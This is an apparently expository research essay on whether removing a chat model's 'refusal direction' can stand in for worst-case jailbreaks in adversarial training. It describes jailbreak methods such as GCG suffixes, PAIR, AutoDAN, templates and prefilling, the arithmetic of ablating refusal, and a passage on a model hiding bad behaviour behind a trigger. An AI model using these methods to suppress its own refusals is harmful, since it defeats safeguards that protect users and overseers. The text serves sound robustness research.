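# Can removing a language model's refusal feature stand in for worst-case adversarial inputs?

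## The claim and the concepts it rests on

Refusal feature ablation is an edit to the internal state of a chat model. The model carries a long vector of numbers from layer to layer for each piece of text it reads. The vectors for harmful requests differ on average from those for harmless ones along a certain direction. The edit removes each vector's component along that direction, and the model then tends to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024) described this effect. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, September 2024; published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference) argues that hostile prompts work by suppressing the same component, so the edit can stand in for the worst prompt an attacker might find, and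 developers can train against the edit without searching for that prompt. Because the edit requires access to a model's internals, most of the evidence on this claim comes from open models, which have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025.

### Refusal, and the inputs that defeat it

After pretraining, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of any text. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it on instructions, dialogue and safety data. The safety data pair harmful requests with refusals or record that raters preferred the refusing answer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation among the common methods. The training data specify what the model should output on the training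 examples, but they don't determine how it computes that output or how it responds to prompts unlike the examples.

An input attack exploits that gap. It changes the text the model receives so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a short string to the request and swaps its tokens one at a time, using the model's gradients to find swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. The attacker needs the model's weights, and the resulting suffix usually reads as gibberish. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) needs only the target model's replies, which a second language model uses to keep revising the request. AutoDAN uses a genetic search that varies a population of candidate prompts and keeps those that score best. Manual templates are fixed, handwritten wrappers for requests, and HarmBench includes a set of them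 called HumanJailbreaks. Code-formatted requests recast the question as a programming or data-handling task. If the interface allows it, an attacker can also leave the request unchanged and prefill the answer by writing its opening, which the model then continues.

Yu and colleagues call the mechanism universal, but their evidence comes from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks, and does not cover code formatting or prefilling.

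Researchers score attacks by attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a judge model or a rule counts as answered. A lower rate indicates a safer model. Rates from different papers are hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the string-matching rules earlier papers used, changing only the number of tokens the target model generates could change the rate by up to 30%.

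### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is the standard remedy from image recognition. At each step the developer looks for the change to the input that hurts the model most, and then updates the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the objective, after earlier work by Madry and colleagues. In slightly different notation it has two parts:

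$$W_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in T(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_\theta(x_i,y_i).$$

Let $f_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$, and let $y$ be the right response to a prompt $x$ (a refusal if $x$ is harmful). The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output departs from $y$. $T(x)$ is the set of changes $\delta$ to the prompt that the developer allows for, and $W_\theta$ is the highest loss that any change in this set can cause on that prompt. Training looks for weights that minimise the average of $W_\theta$ over the $n$ prompts in the dataset. "Worst case" is therefore defined only relative to a stated $T(x)$.

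For an image, $T(x)$ is a small ball around the pixel values, and the gradient gives the direction of a harmful change. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single gradient step can be enough to attack an image and that strong schemes use fewer than ten. Text has no such ball because no continuous path leads from one string to the next. The search instead has to propose candidates and score them, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. Each step of GCG takes one gradient and scores 128 candidates. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts this as roughly 130 forward passes (runs of the model over the text), not including the work of generating and judging an answer. Finding one working string could take hours on several GPUs, according to Jain and colleagues.

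Training requires such a string for each of many examples, and new ones as the weights change. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) divides the compute for adversarial training between weight updates and search, and uses the common approximation that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. We can use that approximation to compare three methods. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, searches for GCG suffixes during training. CAT, from Xhonneux and colleagues, uses gradients to search for a small shift in the token embeddings, the vectors through which text enters the model. ReFAT, which Yu and colleagues built on their claim, removes the refusal feature instead of searching. The last column gives the extra compute as a multiple of that for an ordinary fine-tuning step (one forward and one backward pass), assuming texts of equal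 length.

| Method | Extra forward passes per example | Extra backward passes per example | Extra cost, in ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,565 | 5 | about 860 |
| CAT | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ReFAT | 0.5 | 0 | about 0.2 |

R2D2 is also much slower in measured time. On one GPU with Mistral-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues timed a weight update at 1,568 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for CAT, though R2D2's batches were four times as large. Yu and colleagues put ReFAT's advantage over R2D2 at 1,700-fold, but that figure counts only forward passes. Including backward passes lowers it to about 1,000-fold.

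An earlier attempt to train without a search had failed. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B to refuse harmful prompts that people had written during red-teaming, but this changed the success rate of suffixes found by search by less than one percent. Xhonneux and colleagues kept the search but used a set $T(x)$ that is easier to search, made up of small shifts to the embeddings, most of which correspond to no text. Robustness to text attacks still improved. It rose against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR in Gemma-2B and Zephyr-7B, though PAIR still often succeeded against CAT-trained Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The test set had only 40 harmful requests. Still, by mid-2024 there was a precedent for protecting a model against real prompts by training it on an artificial internal change, and Yu and colleagues proposed a change that needs no search.

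### The residual stream and the refusal feature

A transformer, the architecture of these models, keeps one vector per token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer computes two contributions, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network, and adds both:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

The running sum $h$ is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and token, for one input, is an activation, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B.

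Many interpretability researchers work on the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions in this space. Such a direction is called a linear feature. If $\hat r$ is a unit vector along it, the dot product $\hat r^{\top}h$ is the coordinate of the activation $h$ along the feature, which measures how strongly the concept is present.

The refusal feature comes from a subtraction. One runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts, averages the activations within each set, and takes the difference at each layer $l$:

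$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(x).$$

This is the difference-in-means formula. The length of $r^{(l)}$ is the distance between the two averages, and dividing $r^{(l)}$ by that length gives the refusal direction $\hat r$. Yu and colleagues used 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. They read the activation at the last token of the user's turn, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer.

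Arditi and colleagues had used a slightly different method. From 128 prompts of each kind, they computed a candidate vector for each combination of layer and template token after the request. They kept the candidate that worked best on held-out prompts and applied it at all layers, whereas Yu and colleagues use a separate vector for each layer. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing the chosen direction sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

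The evidence does not fully support the name "refusal feature". Arditi and colleagues say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple interpretation. They present their work as an existence proof and leave better extraction methods to others. The formula compares harmful prompts with harmless ones rather than refused prompts with answered ones. Any other systematic difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, in topic or phrasing, will also affect $r$.

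### Three operations that pass for "ablation"

Papers in this literature speak of "ablating" or "removing" the refusal feature and mean different arithmetic by it. Arditi and colleagues project the component to zero:

$$h' = h - \hat r\hat r^{\top}h.$$

Yu and colleagues define ablation as the same projection followed by a correction, which puts back the component that harmless prompts have on average:

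$$h' = h - \hat r\hat r^{\top}h + \bar r_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \bar r_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}\hat r\hat r^{\top}h(x).$$

In the training formula of the same paper, however, they subtract the whole mean-difference vector:

$$h' = h - r.$$

All of these change only the coordinate along $\hat r$, so a single number is enough to follow them. Suppose that harmful prompts have an average coordinate of 6 and harmless prompts an average of 2, so the vector $r$ has length 4. Three harmful prompts could then have coordinates of 9 (strongly harmful), 6 (average) and 3 (borderline).

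| Coordinate before the edit | Project to zero | Project, then add the harmless mean | Subtract the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Both projections erase the differences between prompts, while subtraction preserves them by lowering every prompt's coordinate by 4. Subtraction therefore agrees with the corrected projection only for a prompt exactly at the harmful average. If the model in this example refuses whenever the coordinate exceeds 4, it answers the prompt at 9 after either projection but refuses it after subtraction, which lowers the coordinate only to 5.

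The correction has a practical reason. Yu and colleagues plotted the coordinates and found that harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct do not have coordinates near zero. Setting the coordinate to zero in that model gives an activation a value that ordinary prompts do not produce, which may not stop the refusal and may damage the output in general. In early small-scale experiments, plain zeroing caused significant degradation. Harmless prompts are noticeably closer to zero in Gemma-2B, which Arditi and colleagues had used, and Yu and colleagues suggest this is why the earlier paper reported no such damage. This can explain only part of the difference, because the earlier paper also zeroed the direction in Llama-3-8B and found benchmark scores close to the original for nearly all its models. The two groups choose their vectors differently, which may account for the rest.

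*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) gives the general argument that a coordinate of zero is an arbitrary reference point, because nothing about a network makes the zero vector mean that a concept is absent. One has to choose a reference, and the paper uses the harmless mean. At its lowest standard setting, the paper's edit is the corrected projection, applied at one layer near the middle of the model. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent (non-transformer) model, projection to zero produced gibberish, while the corrected projection produced fluent text.

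The switch to subtraction during training is harder to explain. Yu and colleagues write that they left out the harmless-mean term to save computation, since it brought little improvement in preliminary runs. Leaving that term out of their definition would give projection to zero, but their printed training formula and pseudocode subtract $r$ instead, which is not equivalent, as the table shows. Projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once, but subtractions at successive layers may accumulate, because the effect of each carries through the residual stream to the next layer. If two layers had the same direction and averages, the prompt at 9 would go to 5 and then to 1. The published formula does not make clear whether the subtractions accumulate, so the strength of the edit during training is uncertain.

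### What "surrogate" can mean

Yu and colleagues make three claims in their abstract, and discussions of the work tend to run them together.

One reading, the same-change reading, is that attacks "share a universal mechanism", namely the ablation of the refusal feature. It holds if a successful attack changes the plain prompt's activations in the way that ablation would, and if this change is what makes the attack work.

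Another is about severity. Ablation, they write, "approximates the worst-case perturbation of offsetting model safety". To make this precise they restate the min-max objective for activations:

$$V_\theta(x) = \min_{\delta\in T(x)} z_\theta(H_x+\delta), \qquad \max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_\theta(x_i).$$

$V_\theta(x)$ is the lowest safety score that an allowed change can produce on prompt $x$. $H_x$ is the set of activations for that prompt, and $\delta$ is now a change to those activations, such as any vector up to a certain length. The score $z$ measures safety by comparing the probability of a refusal $y_r$ with that of a compliant answer $y_c$. The minimum and maximum have swapped places because a high safety score is desirable and a high loss is not. The paper calls $z$ a log likelihood ratio but prints a quotient of two log-probabilities. Both logarithms are negative,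 so the quotient wrongly rises as compliance becomes more likely. The difference $\log p(y_r) - \log p(y_c)$ has the intended sign. The worst-case reading holds if ablation nearly solves the inner minimisation, meaning that no allowed change lowers $z$ much further.

The remaining claim, the training reading, is that a model trained to refuse while its refusal feature is removed will also resist hostile prompts. This reading is the most useful to a developer.

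A toy model shows how the same-change reading can be true while the worst-case reading is false. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $r$ along the refusal direction and $s$ along another, and the model refuses when $r+3s$ exceeds 6. A harmful prompt at $r=6$, $s=1$ scores 9, so the model refuses. Suppose also that every known attack lowers $r$ from 6 to 2, which brings the score to 5, so the model answers. Ablation makes the same change, so the same-change reading is true. The worst-case reading is false because ablation lowers the score by 4, while a change of the same length in the most damaging direction would lower it by about 12.6.

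Suppose the model now refuses when the score $3r+s$ exceeds 18. Ablation lowers the score by 12, and the worst change of the same size would lower it by 12.6. But there may be no prompt that shifts $r$ by much while keeping the request intact, and attackers may succeed by lowering $s$ by 2, which takes the score from 19 to 17. In that case, the worst-case reading approximately holds, but real attacks do something different from ablation.

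The worst-case reading implies the training reading only with further premises. Adversarial training relies on the fact that a model that refuses under the most damaging member of $T(x)$ refuses under every member. For this to protect against real prompts, $T(x)$ has to contain the changes those prompts cause, ablation has to remain the worst change while training alters the weights, and what the model learns on the training requests has to carry over to others. The second premise can easily fail in the second toy model. Training under ablation may teach that model to ignore $r$ and refuse based on $s$ alone, after which an attacker would target $s$. The same-change reading does not ensure protection for the same reason. It describes attacks on the model as it was before training, and an attacker can search again afterward.

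Successful training does not establish either of the other readings either. Training on the embedding shifts of Xhonneux and colleagues protected models against text attacks, although nobody had shown that suffixes or rewritten prompts produce such shifts. Fine-tuning Gemma-2B without the shifts did not improve robustness, so the shifts did contribute to the protection. But they did not have to be the worst available. Training that took one gradient step instead of the standard ten, and so approximated the worst case more crudely, improved robustness by a comparable amount.

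## Geometry: when removing one direction is the most damaging change

Removing the refusal direction is exactly the worst case in one simple kind of model, where the tendency to refuse is a linear function of a single activation. That model shows which conditions must hold for this to be true, and in a real network each of them can fail separately.

### A linear refusal score

Suppose the safety score of an activation $h$ is

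$$z(h) = w^{\top}h + b,$$

and the model refuses whenever $z(h)$ is positive. The vector $w$ holds the weight that the score gives to each coordinate, and $b$ sets the threshold. The activations with a score of zero form a flat boundary between refusal and compliance, and $w$ is perpendicular to it.

A change $\delta$ to the activation changes the score by $w^{\top}\delta$, so a refused prompt reaches the boundary when $w^{\top}\delta = -z(h)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w^{\top}\delta|$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, with equality only if $\delta$ is parallel to $w$. Therefore

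$$\lVert\delta\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{z(h)}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad \delta^{*} = -\frac{z(h)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w,$$

where $\delta^{*}$ is the shortest change that reaches the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack on image classifiers from this projection onto the nearest boundary, and *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, gives the same closed form.

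Adversarial training usually limits the size of the change and searches for the one that lowers the score most. The worst direction is again $-w$: among all changes of length at most $\varepsilon$, a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $-w$ gives the lowest score, $z(h)-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. A step of the same length along $-\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction and $\varphi$ its angle to $w$, lowers the score by only $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert\cos\varphi$, which is a fraction $\cos\varphi$ of the worst-case reduction. In the two toy models above, this fraction is 0.32 for the one that refuses when $r+3s>6$ and 0.95 for the one that refuses when $3r+s>18$.

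Moving along the refusal direction is the worst case exactly when that direction is parallel to $w$. Yu and colleagues compared it with random directions, but doing more damage than those is a much weaker condition, because in thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to $w$.

### When the mean difference is parallel to $w$

The subtraction that yields the refusal direction makes no reference to $w$. Statistics supplies a link under some assumptions. Let activations on harmful prompts follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_1$, and activations on harmless prompts another with mean $\mu_0$. Let both have the same covariance matrix $S$, which records how widely prompts of one class spread in each direction. The best rule for telling the classes apart compares the two densities:

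$$\log\frac{p_1(h)}{p_0(h)} = (\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}S^{-1}h + \text{constant}.$$

The terms quadratic in $h$ cancel because the classes share $S$, so the rule is linear. Its weight vector is the linear discriminant $w = S^{-1}r$, where $r=\mu_1-\mu_0$. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score separates two such classes better. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same class differ a lot, since a gap between the class averages is less informative there.

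If $S$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the spread is equal in all directions and $S^{-1}r$ is parallel to $r$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the same condition, that the class covariances are equal and spherical. For a particular $r$, a weaker condition is enough: $r$ must be an eigenvector of $S$, a direction that $S$ scales without turning. There is no general reason for a refusal feature to be an eigenvector of $S$.

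Take two dimensions, with the harmless mean at $(0,0)$, the harmful mean at $(2,2)$, and $S=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, so that the second coordinate has four times the variance of the first. Then $r=(2,2)$ and $w=(2,\,0.5)$, and

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{2\cdot 2+2\cdot 0.5}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{4.25}} \approx 0.857.$$

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the boundary passes through the midpoint $(1,1)$, and the score is $z=2h_1+0.5h_2-2.5$. An average harmful prompt scores 2.5. The shortest change that moves it to the boundary is about $(-1.18,\,-0.29)$, with length 1.21. Moving it toward the harmless mean instead reaches the boundary at $(1,1)$ after a distance of 1.41, about 17% further. An attacker limited to a change of length 1.21 can therefore succeed by moving along $-w$, but moving the same distance along $-r$ leaves the score at 0.36, and the model still refuses.

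The penalty is small here because the variances differ only by a factor of four. If the largest variance is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the cosine can fall to $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.8 for a factor of 4 and about 0.2 for a factor of 100. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes a lemma on the angle between these two directions, and studies one through the other in a regime where they are strongly correlated.

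Measurements by Sadeghi and Becker suggest that language models are often not in such a regime. They studied two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Their directions have the form $(S+\lambda I)^{-1}r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ keeps the correction for covariance, and a large one leaves the plain mean difference. With $\lambda$ near the average variance per dimension, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. If $S$ were a multiple of the identity, every direction in the family would be the same and there would be no gap. They didn't test refusal, so the size of the gap for harmful and harmless prompts is unknown.

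### Telling prompts apart and controlling refusal

So far, $w$ has had two meanings. In the linear score, it is the direction to which refusal is most sensitive. In the Gaussian model, it is the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. These directions can differ, because an activation can carry information about harm that no later layer uses, and a model can base refusal on a feature that separates the two sets of prompts rather poorly.

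Suppose the later layers in the example use only the second coordinate to determine whether the model refuses. Then the model's own $w$ is $(0,1)$. The mean difference has a cosine of 0.71 with $w$, compared with only 0.24 for the best separator, $(2,\,0.5)$. The mean difference is therefore a much better direction to remove, even though it is a worse detector.

Sadeghi and Becker found something similar for truthfulness. They added each direction to the activations at a strength that disturbed predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount. The best detector moved the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference. Intermediate directions had 27–56% more effect, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when detection and steering used matching texts. For every combination of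 model and concept at the main layer, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection were.

This gives some support to the decision by Arditi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues not to correct for covariance. The correction would give a better detector of harmful prompts, but quite possibly a worse edit. However, the comparison covers only one family of directions between two endpoints, and it leaves out nearly all of the thousands of dimensions in which a more damaging direction could lie. Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal depends on the refusal direction by deleting and adding it. Its cosine with the model's own $w$ is therefore well away from zero, but their experiments don't show that the cosine is close to one.

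### Where the derivation breaks

In a transformer, many further layers compute the score from the activation, and the score is not linear in the activation. Its gradient still gives a $w$, but only locally, and the direction changes as the activation moves. DeepFool therefore approximates the network as linear, steps to the approximate boundary, and repeats. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that this procedure is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

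The size of the error depends on the length of the step. Let $w$ be the gradient at the starting activation, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. A step of length $\varepsilon$ along $-\hat r$ then falls short of the worst step of the same length by at most

$$\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert(1-\cos\varphi) + M\varepsilon^{2}.$$

The first term comes from pointing in the wrong direction, and the second comes from curvature. The curvature term grows with the square of the step's length, and ablation takes a long step, roughly from the typical harmful activation to the typical harmless one. So even if the step were perfectly aligned with the gradient at the start, another change of the same length could be more damaging.

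Refusal may also depend on more than one score. If a model refuses whenever any of several scores is positive, an attacker has to lower all of them, and deleting one direction may not be enough.

The choice of norm matters as well. Euclidean length treats all directions alike, and other measures of size make other directions the most damaging. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, use a limit on the largest change to any single entry. To a linear approximation, the worst step then moves every entry by the full amount allowed, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. For the example with $w=(2,\,0.5)$ and a harmful prompt at $(2,2)$, four measures give these results:

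| Measure of size | Most damaging direction | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | $-w$ | $(-1.18,\,-0.29)$ |
| Largest single entry | minus the signs of $w$ | $(-1,\,-1)$ |
| Sum of absolute entries | the entry with the largest weight only | $(-1.25,\,0)$ |
| Length scaled by covariance, $\sqrt{\delta^{\top}S^{-1}\delta}$ | $-Sw$ | $(-1,\,-1)$ |

The mean difference is the worst direction under two of the four measures. Under the limit on single entries, this is a coincidence, because the two entries of $r$ happen to be equal. The other measure, the covariance-scaled length, counts a change as small if prompts of the same class already vary a lot in its direction. Its worst direction is $-Sw$. If the model refuses by the best separator, $w=S^{-1}r$, this equals $-r$ for any $S$, so the result doesn't assume equal spread. Applying it to attacks also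 requires a reason to measure them this way. One possible reason is that a prompt can more easily push an activation where activations already vary, but ordinary variation among prompts is at best a rough guide to what an optimised suffix can do.

Yu and colleagues edit every layer during training, so the damage also depends on how the change is divided among layers. Suppose the score is linear in the changes at two layers and three times as sensitive to the first. For a fixed total Euclidean length, the worst change is three times as large at the first layer as at the second. Ablation changes each layer by an amount that depends on the activations' coordinates along the feature direction there. If it changes the second layer three times as much as the first, it does only 60% of the worst-case damage for the same total length, even with the right direction at both. The division among tokens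 matters too. The feature comes from a single token, but an attack rewrites or adds text, which changes activations at many positions and affects later tokens through attention.

Finally, ablation does not adjust its step to the distance from the boundary. In the earlier example with a refusal threshold of 4, resetting an average harmful prompt to the harmless mean moves it twice the distance needed to reach the boundary, while subtraction leaves the strongly harmful prompt short of it. Overshooting only adds damage in a linear model, but in a real one it takes the activation further from the region where the gradient was accurate. The length of the reset also varies between prompts, so even in the ideal case it is the worst change of its own length, not the worst within a single limit for all prompts.

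### What a search over activations can guarantee

There is a way to get a guarantee without knowing which change is worst. Let $A(x)$ be the set of activation changes that permitted rewrites of the prompt $x$ can cause, and let $B(x)$ be a larger set that contains all of them. A minimum over a larger set can't be higher, so

$$\min_{\delta\in B(x)} z(H_x+\delta) \;\le\; \min_{\delta\in A(x)} z(H_x+\delta).$$

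A full search of $B(x)$ therefore finds a change at least as damaging as the most damaging input. If the model still refuses at the point in $B(x)$ where refusal is weakest, no permitted rewrite can make it comply.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) turns this logic into a training method for small image classifiers. The set of final-layer activations that small pixel changes can produce has a complicated shape, so the method encloses it in a convex set. It then computes a lower bound on the margin by which the right answer wins within the convex set, and trains the network to raise that bound. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one network trained this way had a guaranteed test error below 5.8% against any attack that changed each pixel by less than 0.1. The method can raise false alarms, because a loose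 enclosure includes activations that no actual image produces, and a network may fail on those while being safe on every real input.

The guarantee holds only if $B(x)$ contains every change an input can cause and the search finds the lowest score in $B(x)$ or a value below it. Gradient search doesn't meet the second requirement, since it can stop at a low score and miss a lower one. Ablation evaluates only one point of $B(x)$, which doesn't bound how low an attack can push the score. Suppose the lowest score in $B(x)$ is −3 and the worst real prompt brings the score to −1. Ablation might give −2, which is lower than any prompt can reach, or it might give +1, in which case the model refuses under ablation but complies with an attacker. A developer who knows only the ablation score can't tell whether an attack could push the score lower.

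If some permitted prompt did produce the ablated activations, the worst permitted prompt would be at least as damaging as ablation. That lower bound would help demonstrate a weakness, but a safety claim needs an upper bound on the damage prompts can do.

### From searching inputs to searching activations

Training against changes to internal layers began in image recognition. Adversarial training defines a set of allowed changes to the input, and Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa defined similar sets for the activations at intermediate layers. To save computation, they stored the gradients from one batch of images and used their signs to perturb the next batch. Their main aim was better accuracy on ordinary images. In a small network trained on grey-scale pictures, their method raised accuracy from 39.5% to 43.3%, while training on perturbed inputs raised it to 40.5%.

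AI safety researchers arrived at a similar idea because of a different worry. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger considered a model that behaves badly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored. No adversary could write that input during training, though it might turn up later. Following a proposal by Paul Christiano, Hubinger suggested letting the adversary describe a kind of input, such as "an input that contains X", instead of producing one. Christiano had required that such a relaxation make it easy for the adversary to find a failure if one exists, while keeping it easy enough for the model never to fail.

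Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Latent Adversarial Training* applied the relaxation to activations. An adversary that can edit the model's internal state only has to find the internal switch that the factors would flip; it doesn't need to factor the number. But an unrestricted adversary could force any output by rewriting the last layer, which would violate Christiano's second condition. Jermyn therefore proposed keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, limiting it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of its changes. A commenter replied that a cap on each activation might make the switch impossible to flip directly, and suggested using a different norm, one that limits the total change and lets the adversary make a few large changes or many small ones.

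Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on image models and on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They split the network into an early part $f$ and a late part $g$ and moved the perturbation from one side of $f$ to the other:

$$\text{input: } \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x+\delta)),y\big), \qquad \text{latent: } \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big).$$

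They aimed to cover failures for which developers have no example input, not to stop attackers who can edit activations. They call the method a relaxation because real inputs cannot produce every internal state.

Latent adversarial training is a relaxation in a looser sense than Wong and Kolter's. Experimenters choose the radius of the ball of allowed changes, and Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch. A real prompt can shift activations beyond these limits, so the set may not contain every change an attacker can cause, and the gradient search doesn't fully cover the set. The method therefore has to be justified by experiment, and its results varied. On images, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks 68% more than input training did. In text classification, the advantage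 was about 1%. In some configurations, both kinds of training made a language model more susceptible to a trojan, a hidden trigger planted during earlier training.

Casper and colleagues had their adversary raise the model's loss in any way it could. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a 2024 successor whose perturbations target particular harmful behaviours. ReFAT goes further and replaces the maximum over $\delta$ with a single $\delta$ that the developer computes from averages. Part of its justification is that real attacks already make much the same change.

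## Measurements: how real attacks move a model's activations

If successful attacks make the same change as ablating the refusal feature, they should move a model's activations in roughly the same way. Yu and colleagues measured the direction of that movement and found that attacks do tend to move activations as ablation does. Other groups have found a component that many attacks share, but also attacks that leave much of the refusal signal in place.

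### The average shift under four attacks

Yu and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and attacked each with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks. Their models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, which date from 2023 and 2024. They kept the cases in which HarmBench's classifier judged the attack successful. For an attack $A$ that succeeded on $n$ requests $x_i$, the mean shift at layer $l$ is

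$$s_A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[h^{(l)}(A(x_i)) - h^{(l)}(x_i)\Big].$$

They then computed the cosine $c$ between this shift and $-r^{(l)}$, the negative of the refusal feature. The cosine is 1 if the attack moves the average activation in exactly the direction of ablation, and 0 if it moves the average activation at right angles to that direction.

Yu and colleagues plot the cosines by layer, with 99% confidence bands, but don't give the values in the text. They report that the shifts from all four attacks "align well" with the negative refusal feature at every layer except the earliest ones, and that the average cosines are significantly higher than chance. To estimate chance, they randomly split the pooled harmful and harmless prompts into two groups and used the difference between the group averages in place of $r$.

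Any consistent alignment with the attack shift will beat a random split, because a random split has no preferred sign and its cosine with the shift averages about zero. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a uniformly random one has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be more than six standard deviations above zero, but 99% of the shift's squared length would still lie in other directions.

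Yu and colleagues also plotted the shifts using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They computed the first two directions from harmful and harmless prompts at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then projected plain and attacked requests onto them. The arrow from plain to attacked requests points in much the same direction as the arrow from harmful to harmless prompts. In plots for other layers and models, attacked prompts move closer to the harmless cluster in the upper layers.

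The choice of plane favours this result. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts is a main source of variation in the data, so the plane will nearly contain the direction of that gap, and the projection discards any part of an attack's shift that lies outside the plane. Suppose a shift has 3 units along $-\hat r$, 1 unit along the other axis of the plane and 9 units outside it. Its cosine with $-\hat r$ is 0.95 in the plot and 0.31 in the full space. Yu and colleagues also adjusted the positions and lengths of the arrows for readability, so the plot doesn't show how far an attack moves the activations.

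### What the average leaves out

Distance matters because ablation is a change of a particular size. It moves the average harmful prompt by $\lVert r\rVert$ along $-\hat r$. The fraction of that movement that an attack achieves is

$$f = \frac{c\,\lVert s_A\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

With $\lVert r\rVert=4$, an attack with a shift of length 10 and a cosine of only 0.3 achieves 75% of the ablation, so a low cosine doesn't rule out the same-change reading. Attacks add or rewrite text, which alters topic, format and style, and much of the movement may have nothing to do with refusal. An attack with a cosine of 0.9 but a shift of length 1 achieves only 23% of the ablation, so a high cosine doesn't establish that an attack removes much of the feature.

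Averaging also raises the cosine. If every attacked prompt moves 1 unit along $-\hat r$ and 5 units in its own direction, unrelated to the others, each prompt's shift has a cosine of 0.20 with $-\hat r$. Averaging over 100 prompts largely cancels the unrelated movements, so the mean shift has a cosine of 0.89. The cancellation will be weaker for a fixed template, which adds the same text to every request. The mean can also hide subgroups. An average loss of 3 units of the refusal coordinate could come from half the prompts losing 6 units and the other half losing none.

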